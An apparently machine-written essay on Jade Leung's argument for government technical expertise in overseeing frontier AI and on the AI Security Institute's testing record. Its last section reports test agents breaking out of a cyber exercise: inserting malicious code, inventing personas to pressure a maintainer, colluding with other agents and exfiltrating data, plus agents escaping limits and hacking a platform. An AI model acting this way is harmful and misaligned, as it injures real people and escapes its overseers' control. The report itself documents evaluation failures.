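# Jade Leung's case for technical expertise inside government to oversee frontier AI

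## Jade Leung's career and the 2018 argument for company leadership

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few companies make. Somebody has to judge whether such a model is safe enough to release, and the people who know most about it work for the company that wants to sell it. Jade Leung, a governance researcher who went from Oxford to OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) and then into the British government, has focused on who should make that judgement and whose knowledge they should rely on. In 2018 she argued that AI companies should take the lead because they had expertise that governments lacked. Since 2023 she has argued that governments must build that expertise themselves, and she spent three years in the British government trying to do so.

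Much of the judging of AI models happens through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. A government that wants a say over frontier AI needs to consider both its technical capacity and its legal power, since it can have plenty of one and very little of the other. State technical capacity is the staff, tools and access to models that a government needs to test AI systems itself and understand the results. Legal power is the authority to make a company disclose information or submit to testing, or to block a release.

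The AI Security Institute (AISI) is Britain's main investment in technical capacity. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. AISI tests leading models before companies release them, informs policymakers in Britain and allied countries about emerging risks, and funds research on reducing those risks.

Its forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, addressed both parts of the problem, neutrality and competence, in its first progress report, in September 2023. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral third party had to develop the evaluations, or AI companies would be "marking their own homework". A neutral evaluator is useful only if it is also competent, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had said that May that there was "no one in the government who could get it right". In the same report, the UK government replied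 that this could not be true if society was to come through the current rate of progress in AI successfully, which states the need for expertise more than it rebuts Schmidt.

### Leung's roles since 2017

Leung co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and was its first head of research and partnerships. BusinessCloud says she was there from 2017 to 2020. She finished an Oxford doctorate on the politics of AI in 2019. National Technology News reports in *UK government appoints former OpenAI executive as new AI adviser* that she worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, first advising on governance and then leading the governance team. The AI Summit London's speaker biography, *Jade Leung*, says her work there covered safety standards, international cooperation and regulatory approaches for the most advanced systems.

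The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced in its second progress report, in October 2023, that it had recruited Leung from OpenAI. According to TIME's 2024 profile, *Jade Leung*, she left OpenAI to become chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. This combines two steps, because the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, announced that appointment only in May 2024, as one of the changes since February, in the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

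On 15 August 2025 she also became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, succeeding Matt Clifford (Markson, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, 2025). She divided her time between Number 10 and the institute. On 23 September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, that she would give up both full-time posts at the end of the month. She would become vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, which is separate from the 2023 taskforce that became the institute. She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

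### The argument for company-led governance

Leung argued for company leadership in 2018 at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. A transcript followed in April 2019.

Leung (2019), in *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, defined governance broadly as the norms, processes and institutions that steer a group of actors towards solving a collective action problem across borders. Nobody can solve such a problem alone, and each actor has some reason to leave it to others. Governance includes setting rules, creating shared information and benchmarks, getting actors to make commitments, and checking that they keep them. Legislation is one way of doing some of this. The definition matters because anyone who takes governance to mean passing laws will find it obvious that states have to lead.

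She then argued that states are ill-equipped to lead while the rules for AI are still taking shape, and that private AI labs are better placed to do it, possibly best placed. She also argued that those labs already have, or could have, reasons to lead in a way that serves the public. Her proposal for company-led governance therefore concerned the first stage of making rules, standards and practices, with others expected to follow.

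**States are ill-equipped at first.** Leung began by granting the usual case for the state. States have legitimacy, meaning the right to make decisions for the public, though not necessarily the ability to make them well. Only they can legislate, and they have an explicit mandate to provide public goods that nobody else will look after. But she argued that states were losing the ability to govern technology effectively, for several reasons.

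One was scale. AI is a global problem, but a state's authority stops at its border, while multinational companies and civil society groups increasingly exercise authority of their own. Another was speed. Laws treat a technology as fixed, so they go out of date as it changes quickly and sometimes in jumps. The last was uncertainty. She said an institution needs deep in-house expertise to govern something whose course is unclear, and governments "are not the most technology-literate institutions that are around". Without that expertise, they either clamp down early out of fear or do too little too late.

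The remark about literacy was fair and remained so for years. Hogarth wrote in the AI Security Institute's report that when he arrived in Whitehall in June 2023, the department responsible for technology had one AI researcher. But a government can address this complaint by hiring, unlike the one about borders. So the premise Leung relied on most in 2018 was also the one most open to change.

Readers criticized the argument from two sides in replies to the forum version of Leung's talk, *Why companies should be leading on AI governance*. One thought she had made a straw man of regulation. This reader argued that modern regulators don't have to write detailed rules that go out of date. A government can set high-level principles and leave experts to fill in the detail, let a company do as it likes if it can show it has taken suitable precautions, or make named senior people legally responsible.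 The reader cited existing British regulators as examples. This seems right as an answer to Leung's point about speed, but it is a much weaker answer to her point about expertise, since a regulator who asks a company to demonstrate safety still needs staff who can tell a good demonstration from a bad one.

Another reader thought Leung had conceded too much to the state. The reader wrote that philosophers have struggled to show why governments have a special right to be obeyed, and that good laws more plausibly justify a government than the reverse. Companies can also earn a say. A large shipping firm, for example, deserves a voice in port standards because it knows shipping and its customers have in effect endorsed that knowledge by hiring it. The analogy is weaker for frontier AI because many people exposed to a model's risks never chose the product.

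**AI companies are better placed.** Leung argued that the major breakthroughs were coming from private companies, privately funded non-profits and academic labs with close ties to industry. In her view, people inside those organisations see the technology as it develops, so they can guess earlier than anyone else where it is heading and design rules that adapt to it. The organisations also already work across borders through their supply chains, staff and markets. Leung even claimed that no other actor had this ability.

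Even if all of it is true, it shows only that companies can govern well, not that they would want to. Leung told her audience she expected them to suspect her of having drunk the "private sector Kool-Aid".

**Companies can have reasons to act for the public good.** Leung's argument assumes only that they pursue profit. Bad regulation is expensive for companies. In American biotechnology, she said, firms had lost money to blanket product bans and export controls, and firms in several other fields had ended up in litigation. Getting involved early is cheaper. A company that wants to head off regulation will tend to reduce the harm it causes to others, as a regulator would have asked it to do anyway.

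Public opinion has the same effect. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all just faced anger from the public and their own employees over uses of AI, and had responded because losing users and staff costs money. Companies have a further incentive with the most advanced AI, because they need a functioning world to sell things in.

Her best evidence was historical. DNA synthesis companies voluntarily began screening orders for customers who might misuse the material, and this became US policy a couple of years after most American firms had adopted it. Firms such as IBM did much of the early work on strong encryption that later became the American standard. In climate policy, companies have sponsored schemes for disclosing carbon footprints and financial risk. Private practice did come before public rules in these cases, but Leung chose them to illustrate a possibility, and they don't show how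 often companies in a similar position did nothing.

Company-led governance also seems to need a fairly capable state behind it. The claim that companies will behave well to forestall regulation depends on regulators who want the right things and can make a credible threat. If governments understand AI as poorly as Leung said they did, companies might do better by preparing for clumsy rules, or for none.

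An audience member asked why anyone should trust companies with the large questions when they had not fixed the biases in their existing algorithms. Leung replied that the model depends on outside pressure that affects a company's profits, and that bias had perhaps not attracted enough of it. She added that such pressure is hard to apply when people disagree about what counts as fair, so shared definitions and benchmarks are needed. She also said that some companies plausibly care a lot about safety and ethics, while others do not "and they can get away with it".

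The hardest question Leung faced was why AI labs, which represent nobody, would share the public's sense of right and wrong. She began with "I don't know, people," then said that choosing an institution to lead involves trade-offs, and that one could plausibly give up some democratic control for an institution that moves faster and designs better mechanisms. (By 2024 she was telling TIME that a public-interest body outside the companies should make such decisions.) She added that only a handful of labs mattered, which made it feasible to lobby their founders one by one, and that some founders had spoken publicly and consistently about these issues. She said that what the public could do if the labs went the wrong way was "a problem that I haven't figured out how to solve".

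That admission damages the proposal more than she perhaps acknowledged. Speed and good design are very valuable while a company's interests match the public's, but when those interests conflict, the public needs some means of recourse, which the proposal did not provide.

She acknowledged that companies cannot pass laws, that their incentives can diverge from the public's, and that outside organisations are often needed to monitor whether they keep their commitments. She said companies could lead even though they were insufficient on their own, and she hoped for arrangements that would be "private sector-led, but publicly engaged and publicly accountable".

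Two or three years later, another reader asked on the forum whether people at GovAI still agreed with the talk. Markus Anderljung, a researcher there, gave a personal view. He had moved away from the claims that states were ill-equipped and that companies were better placed, because the situation had changed a good deal: AI policy had become prominent in politics and the media, the European Commission had proposed comprehensive legislation, and people had a better idea of which policies made sense. He also doubted that it helped to treat AI governance as a single thing. Companies might well be the right people to develop technical standards that could inform later law, but not to decide how America should update its antitrust rules. He thought companies had incentives to act for the public good, but he was unsure that these outweighed their other incentives, and he did not think Leung had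 believed in 2018 that they would.

### What the 2019 dissertation predicted

Leung's doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, which she submitted in July 2019, has a different purpose from the talk. Leung (2019) set out to model how states, firms and researchers struggle over a "strategic general purpose technology", meaning one that has uses across the whole economy and could also substantially affect national security. Each actor has goals, resources and constraints. The model tracks four resources and constraints: research funding, the capacity to innovate, legislation and public concern.

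The technology's life cycle begins when researchers make the founding discoveries, often with money from a state willing to take early risks. Firms then commercialise the work and take over the funding, and the state's role shrinks to that of a customer. This uneasy balance lasts until something upsets it, such as a rival power or a frightened public. The state then uses the law to regain influence, mainly by controlling what crosses its borders and securing its own access to commercial technology.

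She tested the model on aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States, and found that it broadly fitted but needed some corrections. Governments worried about military leadership and risk much earlier with technologies that began in defence than with civilian ones. They kept more control where the industry depended on them as a buyer. Firms varied more than the model assumed, and some cared much less than others about public opinion.

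In Leung's account, AI began as a civilian technology and had been in its commercial phase since 2013. The table gives her summary of how each actor's position changes as AI matures.

| | State | Firms | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Weaker resource | Stronger resource | Unchanged constraint |
| Capacity to innovate | Weaker resource | Stronger resource | Weaker resource |
| Legislation | Stronger resource | Tighter constraint | Tighter constraint |
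| Public concern | Tighter constraint | Tighter constraint | Unchanged resource |

Leung's predictions about the state matter most for the later debate. She expected its "inclination and capacity" to control AI to grow. This was a prediction about legal power, exercised through legislation and especially export controls. The state had never developed in-house ability in AI comparable to that of firms and researchers, she argued, and its position was getting weaker. Together, these trends would give the state growing authority over a technology it understood less and less. She noted that Amazon and Alphabet spent $16.1 billion and $13.9 billion on research and development in 2017, against $5.3 billion for autonomous and unmanned systems in the US government's 2019 budget. The comparison overstates the companies' lead, since their figures cover research of every kind.

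Leung made three main predictions. She expected the state to use export controls to keep AI from its adversaries, though with limited success, because such controls had done little to stop the spread of cryptography, which is also largely software. She expected firms to split into those willing to work with the military and those unwilling. She also expected researchers to lose influence, which went against the mood of the time. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees had signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, and Google had decided not to renew the contract. Leung thought this might be an anomaly. Amazon and Microsoft employees had made similar demands over government contracts that year, and both companies carried on.

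The thesis is also less favorable to companies than the talk is. Leung described the ethics principles and review boards that AI firms had set up by then, and observed that a cynic would see them as a hurried response to a year of scandals. She rejected the idea that the firms were too big to regulate.

The two works are compatible, since companies could lead at first and the state could still become involved later. But Leung recommended company leadership only in the talk. In the thesis she predicted what states, firms and researchers would do, and her predictions were deliberately conservative because she based them on patterns in earlier technologies. She allowed that AI might be an exception, for instance if a single company became rich enough to escape the usual constraints. In the concluding chapter she called the model descriptive and left the question of where someone might intervene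 to change the pattern for later work.

Clifford, whom Leung later succeeded as the Prime Minister's adviser, interviewed her about the thesis in *Jade Leung* (2021), an episode of his podcast. His own interpretation of it, in the newsletter *TiB 149*, was that "States win in the end".

By the time she finished the thesis, her view of what governments ought to do was shifting too. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that same month, she still wanted companies to accept responsibility in proportion to their influence over the technology. But she said it was "not sufficient to have companies governing themselves", and that soft commitments would at some point have to become law. She also worried that people in her field were relying too heavily on the private labs, partly for the good reason that the labs were building the technology and partly because the people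 there were familiar and easier to deal with.

In that conversation, Leung again discussed governments' lack of knowledge, but this time she said governments should take responsibility for fixing it. Critics complained, she said, that officials lacked the expertise to design good laws. Her research had shown her that major regulation usually follows a public scare, which is a poor time to start learning. In 2019 she thought it was too early for specific policies, and that governments' main task was to prepare to make good ones when the time came.

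## The case for technical expertise inside government

Leung later argued that decisions about frontier AI belong with a public body, and that governments need their own technical staff to make those decisions well. The argument is spread across interviews, official statements and papers she co-wrote. It has four premises, some more clearly hers than others.

1. Governing a technology that changes quickly and unpredictably takes expert knowledge of it. *(Leung's own position since 2018.)*
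2. A government cannot rely only on what AI companies report about their models, because the companies gain from releasing them. *(A co-authored position. The emphasis on the companies' gain is a reconstruction.)*
3. Decisions this important belong to a body that represents the public. *(Leung's own words, to TIME.)*
4. A government can build enough expertise to check the companies' claims. *(A reconstruction from her remarks about the AI Security Institute.)*

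If all four hold, a government that wants to oversee frontier AI has good reason to build technical capacity. The British government had reached that conclusion by November 2023, a month after Leung joined it. It wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that responsible action on advanced AI "requires governments to develop their own sophisticated technical and sociotechnical expertise".

### What Leung has said

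Leung has consistently argued since the 2018 talk that governments need expert knowledge. In their November 2024 post *Our First Year*, Ilott, then the institute's director, and Leung, its chief technology officer, proposed that governments get that knowledge through measurement. If people worry that a model might help with cyberattacks or resist human control, they wrote, "let's measure that risk". The results would help governments decide whether, when and how to intervene. Leung was still worried about pace in May 2026, when she said in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that what kept her up at night was the speed of the technology relative to the institutions that have to respond to it.

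Leung has been milder in public about the companies' incentives than some of her colleagues. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the institute, repeated to The New York Times the taskforce's complaint about companies marking their own homework. When Leung commented on the institute's first public report on AI trends, in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), she mentioned only "the importance of independent evaluation". She had been blunter on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2019. She wanted people to reward companies for behaving well, but she also wanted public institutions and civil society groups to catch companies that talked as if they served the public while acting differently.

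Without anyone lying, a company under pressure to release a model can stop testing a little early, choose tests it expects to pass, or read an ambiguous result generously. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that before the institute existed, this kind of safety testing could happen only inside companies, which had a market incentive to go ahead regardless of what the tests found.

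Leung's clearest statements are about legitimacy. In 2024 she told Perrigo, the TIME journalist who profiled her, that "by definition" such decisions have to be made outside the organisations developing AI. In January 2025 she told TIME that there "aren't really legitimate sources" of those decisions apart from governments. Perrigo wrote both articles, and both contain the same sentence about wanting a public-interest body that genuinely represents people, so they may draw on a single interview.

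"By definition" is too strong, because companies decide every day whether to sell products that carry some risk, and most people accept this. Leung's point is more persuasive if it applies only to decisions that could expose the public to severe harm. Even then, the British government represents less than one per cent of the people a widely released model could affect. Ilott and Leung partly acknowledged this problem when they wrote that no country could make AI safe alone. They hoped governments would agree in advance on which harms to worry about and how to detect them.

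Leung's remarks about legitimacy also concern who should make decisions. They don't establish who should run the tests, since a minister could make a legitimate decision using evidence from a private laboratory.

Leung came closest to a general claim about whether a government can build the expertise when she told Perrigo that the institute was "the best single place" to have a model evaluated across a range of risks. She was comparing the institute with other places a company might go for testing. She did not claim that its staff knew as much about AI as the companies' staff, or that they needed to. For the premise to hold, the institute's staff need only know enough to catch a false or careless claim.

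### What changed after 2018

Leung still thinks that governing AI takes expertise and that governments have had too little of it. In 2018 she treated the shortage as a reason for companies to lead. By 2019 she was saying that governments should fix it, and from October 2023 her job was to fix it.

Leung's position on legitimacy changed more. In 2018 she was willing to give up some democratic control in return for speed and better-designed rules. She did not propose this trade in the TIME interviews. But she had already returned to the concern in 2019, well before she joined a government, when she explained on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that GovAI surveyed Americans about AI partly because governance ultimately needs public legitimacy. She also said that relying on the founders of AI companies to be good people was "not a very robust strategy", although she thought it was working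 at the time.

In the 2018 talk, Leung suggested that civil society organisations should monitor whether companies kept their commitments. The institute instead put much of the technical work of checking models inside government.

Leung's view of national-security agencies at the time contrasts more sharply with her later work. In *The Role of Existing Institutions in AI Strategy*, a debate at a 2018 workshop, she and Seth Baum, who worked at a think tank on global catastrophes, discussed whether people worried about AI should engage with America's defence and security establishment. Baum was fairly relaxed about it, but Leung wanted much more caution. She thought these agencies were more competent than people assumed and would tend to treat anything they learned about AI as a route to military advantage, so for every useful conversation she could imagine many harmful ones. She later helped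 build an institute where, as TIME reported, national-security officials test models alongside AI researchers. This doesn't strictly conflict with her earlier warning, since the workshop was about the United States and she limited the warning to that stage.

Hiring experts does not address her 2018 complaints about borders and slow legislation. The institute has dealt with borders by working with its counterparts abroad, including on joint tests with the American institute. Her remark to The New York Times suggests she doesn't think anyone has solved the problem of speed.

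Leung did not describe this as a change of view in either TIME article, or give a reason for it. The two views are compatible, since she meant companies to lead only in the first stage, but she has not said she sees them that way.

### The papers Leung co-wrote

Three papers from the years between show how proposals for outside checking developed in the groups Leung worked with. All had many authors, so they are weaker evidence of her own views than her interviews are.

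*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) addressed outsiders' inability to verify what AI developers said about their own conduct. Leung was one of its nearly sixty authors. The paper proposed ways to make such claims checkable, including third-party audits, rewards for people who find flaws, and better records of how developers build their systems. It gave governments a supporting role, which was to fund more computing power for academics so that they could test the industry's claims. This fits Leung's 2018 view that someone outside the companies should monitor them, but the paper did not propose that the state become an expert tester itself.

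The next two papers appeared in 2023, the year Leung left OpenAI, and GovAI's profile of Leung lists both among her publications. In *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) said testers need to find out both whether a model is capable of causing extreme harm and whether it is inclined to use that capability. They wanted developers to run such tests themselves and to open their models to outside researchers and auditors. They also recommended that policymakers require external audits of highly capable general-purpose models. This went considerably further than the 2020 paper, which had called for more research into how audits might work.

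The white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the state a larger role. Six months later, two of its co-authors, Anderljung and Korinek (2024), summarised the argument in an article with the same main title. They wrote that self-regulation was a useful first step but very unlikely to protect the public sufficiently. They wanted regulators to see what companies were developing, enforce safety standards and perhaps license the most advanced models. They also wanted outside experts to examine a company's risk assessment with a "searching attitude", looking for flaws rather than running a fixed list of tests.

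Anderljung and Korinek argued that for the riskiest systems a company should have to show that its model is safe enough, partly because industry "has far more technical expertise than the regulator". Otherwise, the party with less knowledge would have to prove that the model was dangerous. But regulators would still need substantial expertise to understand the evidence, so they called investment in government AI talent "paramount". Their article supports the claim that governments need people who can judge evidence about AI, but it doesn't require those people to produce all the evidence themselves.

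### A worked example

Suppose a company tells the British government that its new model gives no real help with serious cyberattacks, and an official has to decide whether to believe it. With more expertise and access, the official could check the claim more thoroughly.

An official who has only the company's report can ask what "real help" and "serious" mean and whether the conclusion follows from the results. A careful reader might notice that the company tested an early version of the model, or that it tested the model with its safeguards on, in which case a low score may show only that the model refused to answer. But the official can't tell whether the numbers are right or whether the company ran other tests and left them out. Someone without training might not think to ask any of these questions, so even reading the report well takes some expertise.

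The official can do more with the test data. Suppose the company hands over its tasks, its settings and a full record of every attempt. One task is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The institute uses a task of this length, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours, according to The New York Times. In the company's test, the model failed all ten attempts.

The records show why the model failed. It may have refused to begin, a tool may have crashed, or it may have run out of time at step 30. None of these would show that the model lacked the ability. The official can also work out how much ten failures prove. If the model has a chance *p* of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. For a model that succeeds a quarter of the time, that is about 5.6 per cent, so ten failures are not quite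 enough to rule out that success rate at the usual 95 per cent standard. An attacker who could try such a model ten times would have about a 94 per cent chance of getting in at least once. A hundred failures in a row would rule out success rates above roughly 3 per cent by the same standard.

But the data cover only what the company tried. As an example of what a developer can miss, Anderljung and Korinek note that researchers had wide access to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, for nine months before anyone discovered how much it helped to ask the model to think step by step. An official can use the company's data to check its arithmetic, but not to find out how the model would have done with a better prompt.

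A government with testers and access to the model can check the company's claim. Ilott and Leung describe the main methods. Automated tests use hundreds of questions to estimate a model's abilities quickly. In red-teaming, experts in a particular threat work through realistic scenarios with the model and look for dangerous behaviour. In a human uplift study, which resembles a medical trial, people attempt a potentially harmful task with and without the model's help. This tests the company's claim most directly, because the claim is about how much the model helps people. The testers can also give the model better tools and more time, set it tasks that the company has never seen, and try to break its safeguards.

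The company's claim is false if they find even one reliable way to get serious help from the model. If they find none, the claim has passed a much harder test, but the official still can't call the model safe. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the science of evaluations was not strong enough to rule out all risks, and that, with the access the institute had then, some experiments could be done only inside the companies.

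The example is also relevant to whether government expertise must rival the companies'. To check this claim, the testers need to be about as good as a determined attacker at getting help out of the model. That is demanding, and it gets harder as attackers improve, but it is a different skill from building the model.

### Private evaluators and auditors

A private firm could run every test in that example. Using private firms is the main alternative to Leung's proposal, and the United States is about to try a version of it. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

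If a company hires its own auditor, an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient, which brings back some of the problem the audit was supposed to solve. A government could reduce this problem by assigning auditors to companies, or by paying the auditors from a levy on the industry.

State testers don't need repeat business, but they are not completely independent either. The institute tests unreleased models because companies let it. According to TIME, officials decided early on that staying on good terms with the companies was far more important than antagonising them and risking that access. The British government also wants AI companies to invest in the country. State testers may therefore worry about losing access to models, much as private auditors may worry about losing fees. It is hard to say in general which worry distorts findings more.

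Leung's argument from legitimacy supports state expertise slightly more strongly. An elected government can base its decisions on a private audit, much as it relies on outside experts in other fields. But if nobody in the government can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, the auditor is in effect making the decision. So the government needs some technical staff of its own, though this is far from showing that it needs a large testing laboratory.

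The best argument for having government staff run tests is that people who work with the intelligence agencies may know which weapons or methods of attack are a real concern, and can pass on a warning that nobody could publish. This advantage is smaller than it sounds. The institute agreed not to enter classified information into models running on the companies' computers, so its testers ask about harmless substitutes instead. Irving gave the example of a harmless virus, arguing that a model that can give detailed advice on experiments with it can do the same for a dangerous one. Secret knowledge still helps the testers choose the substitutes and interpret the answers. Governments can also give security clearance to private contractors, so clearance alone is not a reason to employ the testers directly.

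Public accountability is a more mixed advantage. Ministers answer to Parliament for what the institute does, and no private auditor answers to the public in that way. But the institute often keeps its results private, and TIME noted that it often does not say whether companies have acted on its findings. Its reasons are security and the companies' intellectual property. These may be good reasons, but the secrecy leaves voters with little to judge the institute by. A private auditor required to publish a summary of every audit might give the public more information than the institute does.

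Private auditors might also have access to information that government testers lack. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers do not receive details about how companies train and create the top models. A company might open its internal records to an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement, as companies do for financial audits.

People in Leung's field don't necessarily see a choice between government expertise and outside auditors. In May 2025 she spoke at a meeting of 60 experts in Sydney. The United States Studies Centre's *Aligning security and economic interests in the age of AI*, a record of the discussion that attributes no views to individuals, mentions the gap between what companies and governments know about AI systems. It also lists risk assessments by accredited third parties as a good subject for international cooperation. Auditors could sensibly do the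 routine checking, with access to internal records, while state staff repeat a sample of the tests and handle questions that involve secrets. The public institute could then be smaller than one that tests every important model itself, but its staff would have to be skilled enough to challenge the auditors' findings.

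## Whether a government can match the companies' expertise

Leung's argument depends on a government knowing enough about frontier AI to catch a company's false claims. Matching the companies' expertise could also mean being able to test models as skillfully as their developers do, or to build them. AISI doesn't build frontier models, but its record is the best available evidence on how well a government can test them.

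### Money, staff and pay

The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million a year. In May 2026 the New York Times gave a figure of £360 million without saying what period it covered. This is probably a total for several years, since it is about five and a half times the institute's annual figure. At the newspaper's exchange rate, £66 million is about $88 million, nearly nine times the roughly $10 million that its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was to receive in 2026. The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing power in national research programmes.

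This is a large budget for a public testing body, but small compared with an AI company's. Paying thirty researchers $3 million a year each would use all of it. According to the newspaper, many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages to work there. The institute pays everyone except its senior leaders at most £145,000, and it relies on people willing to do what some of them call a government "tour of duty".

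Hiring technical staff for tours of duty at low pay has worked better than one might expect. The technology department started with one AI researcher. By May 2024 the AI Security Institute had more than 30, and according to its homepage it now has over 100 technical staff. (The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees, but it probably counted only technical staff, since the institute lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately.) But tours of duty end, so the institute has to keep finding replacements at the same low pay.

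Ordinary civil service rules make this harder. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at the institute, described the obstacles in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Rigid promotion structures frustrate staff, and slow security clearance can keep experts who haven't lived in Britain long out of classified discussions. Name-blind recruitment and standard interview panels exist for good reasons, but they can make rare technical skills harder to spot. The institute piloted "Class Approvals", which let it hire specialists faster while keeping interviews and oversight.

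In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) judge that the institute has brought top technical talent into government despite the lower salaries. Wallich was more guarded, and said that extending this success to the rest of the public sector would take more effort. The institute shows that a government can assemble such a team if it is willing to make exceptions. It is weaker evidence that a government could do so routinely, or that one without Britain's money and universities could do so at all.

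### What the institute's tests have found

The most detailed public results concern cyberattacks. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The New York Times reported that the institute was the only government body outside America with access to the model. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement.

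The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time. Because these challenges test one skill at a time, the institute also built simulated networks, called cyber ranges, in which an attacker has to chain many steps together. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

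The institute was careful about what this proved, and a less competent evaluator would probably have claimed more. Mythos Preview failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The institute did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck on the range's ordinary office systems. The institute also said it couldn't tell whether the model could break into a well-defended network, because its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

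A month later the institute tested a newer version of the model. It solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few attempts, a gap of at least three successes on The Last Ones would occur by chance perhaps 30 per cent of the time even if the two versions were equally good at it. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement because no model had finished that range before.

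The institute also tests safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. It has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, The New York Times reported, and it got past the protections on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. It passes its findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. These findings are the best evidence that the institute could catch a false claim. Still, finding a flaw is slightly different from catching a false claim, because companies don't usually claim that their safeguards are unbreakable. The institute also keeps much of its work private, so outsiders can't count the false claims it has corrected or missed.

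A government tester is especially useful for comparing rival companies' models, since any company that did this would be grading its competitors. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at cyberattacks, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, so anyone can run the model and remove its safeguards. The institute used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, as well as the longer ranges. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. On The Last Ones, one of the ranges, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model from November 2025.

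The institute concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The lag is roughly the time defenders have to prepare before attackers can get similar abilities without the safeguards. The narrowing is likely but not certain, because the two ranges overlap and the newer one rests on two models. The true lag may be shorter than estimated, because the institute did not try especially hard to get the best out of the open models. The institute also warned that open models might not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made that spring. In a later joint test with the American institute, Kimi K3, another Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models, The Decoder reported.

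It is hard to say whether the institute tests models as well as their makers do. Its published work on cyberattacks is good, although two outside security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, helped build the advanced capture-the-flag tasks, according to The Decoder (2026). The companies that make the models know much more about how they were trained. That knowledge probably matters a great deal for finding out why a model behaves as it does, though little for testing whether it can break into a network.

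### The July 2026 incident

The strongest evidence against the institute's competence comes from one of its own tests. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, in which seven models made a total of 122 runs as AI agents, working through a long task by themselves. The institute had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that companies use to block cyber misuse in order to measure the models' full ability.

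In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations 19 times. In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The institute found no resulting real-world harm.

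Ten runs out of 122 is about 8 per cent, but the rate differed greatly between models. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, or about one in five of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other, out of 35 runs. These figures don't measure how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, because the agents' runs affected one another, and in some runs a badly written prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. Some agents broke out of the task even with correct instructions.

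The institute handled the test poorly, and nobody was watching it as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, but nobody noticed until 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute acknowledged that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had been too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved.

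In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, the minister for AI said that existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incident, along with similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer (Narayan, 2026). The good practice came from the government's own National Cyber Security Centre, so the British state already had the necessary knowledge, but the body it had set up to understand dangerous models had not applied it. This was a failure of management more than of science, but a body that advises on whether companies can control their models should be able to control them during a test.

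The companies did no better than the institute at containment, and made the same kind of mistake. The chair of the science committee wrote in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that several OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

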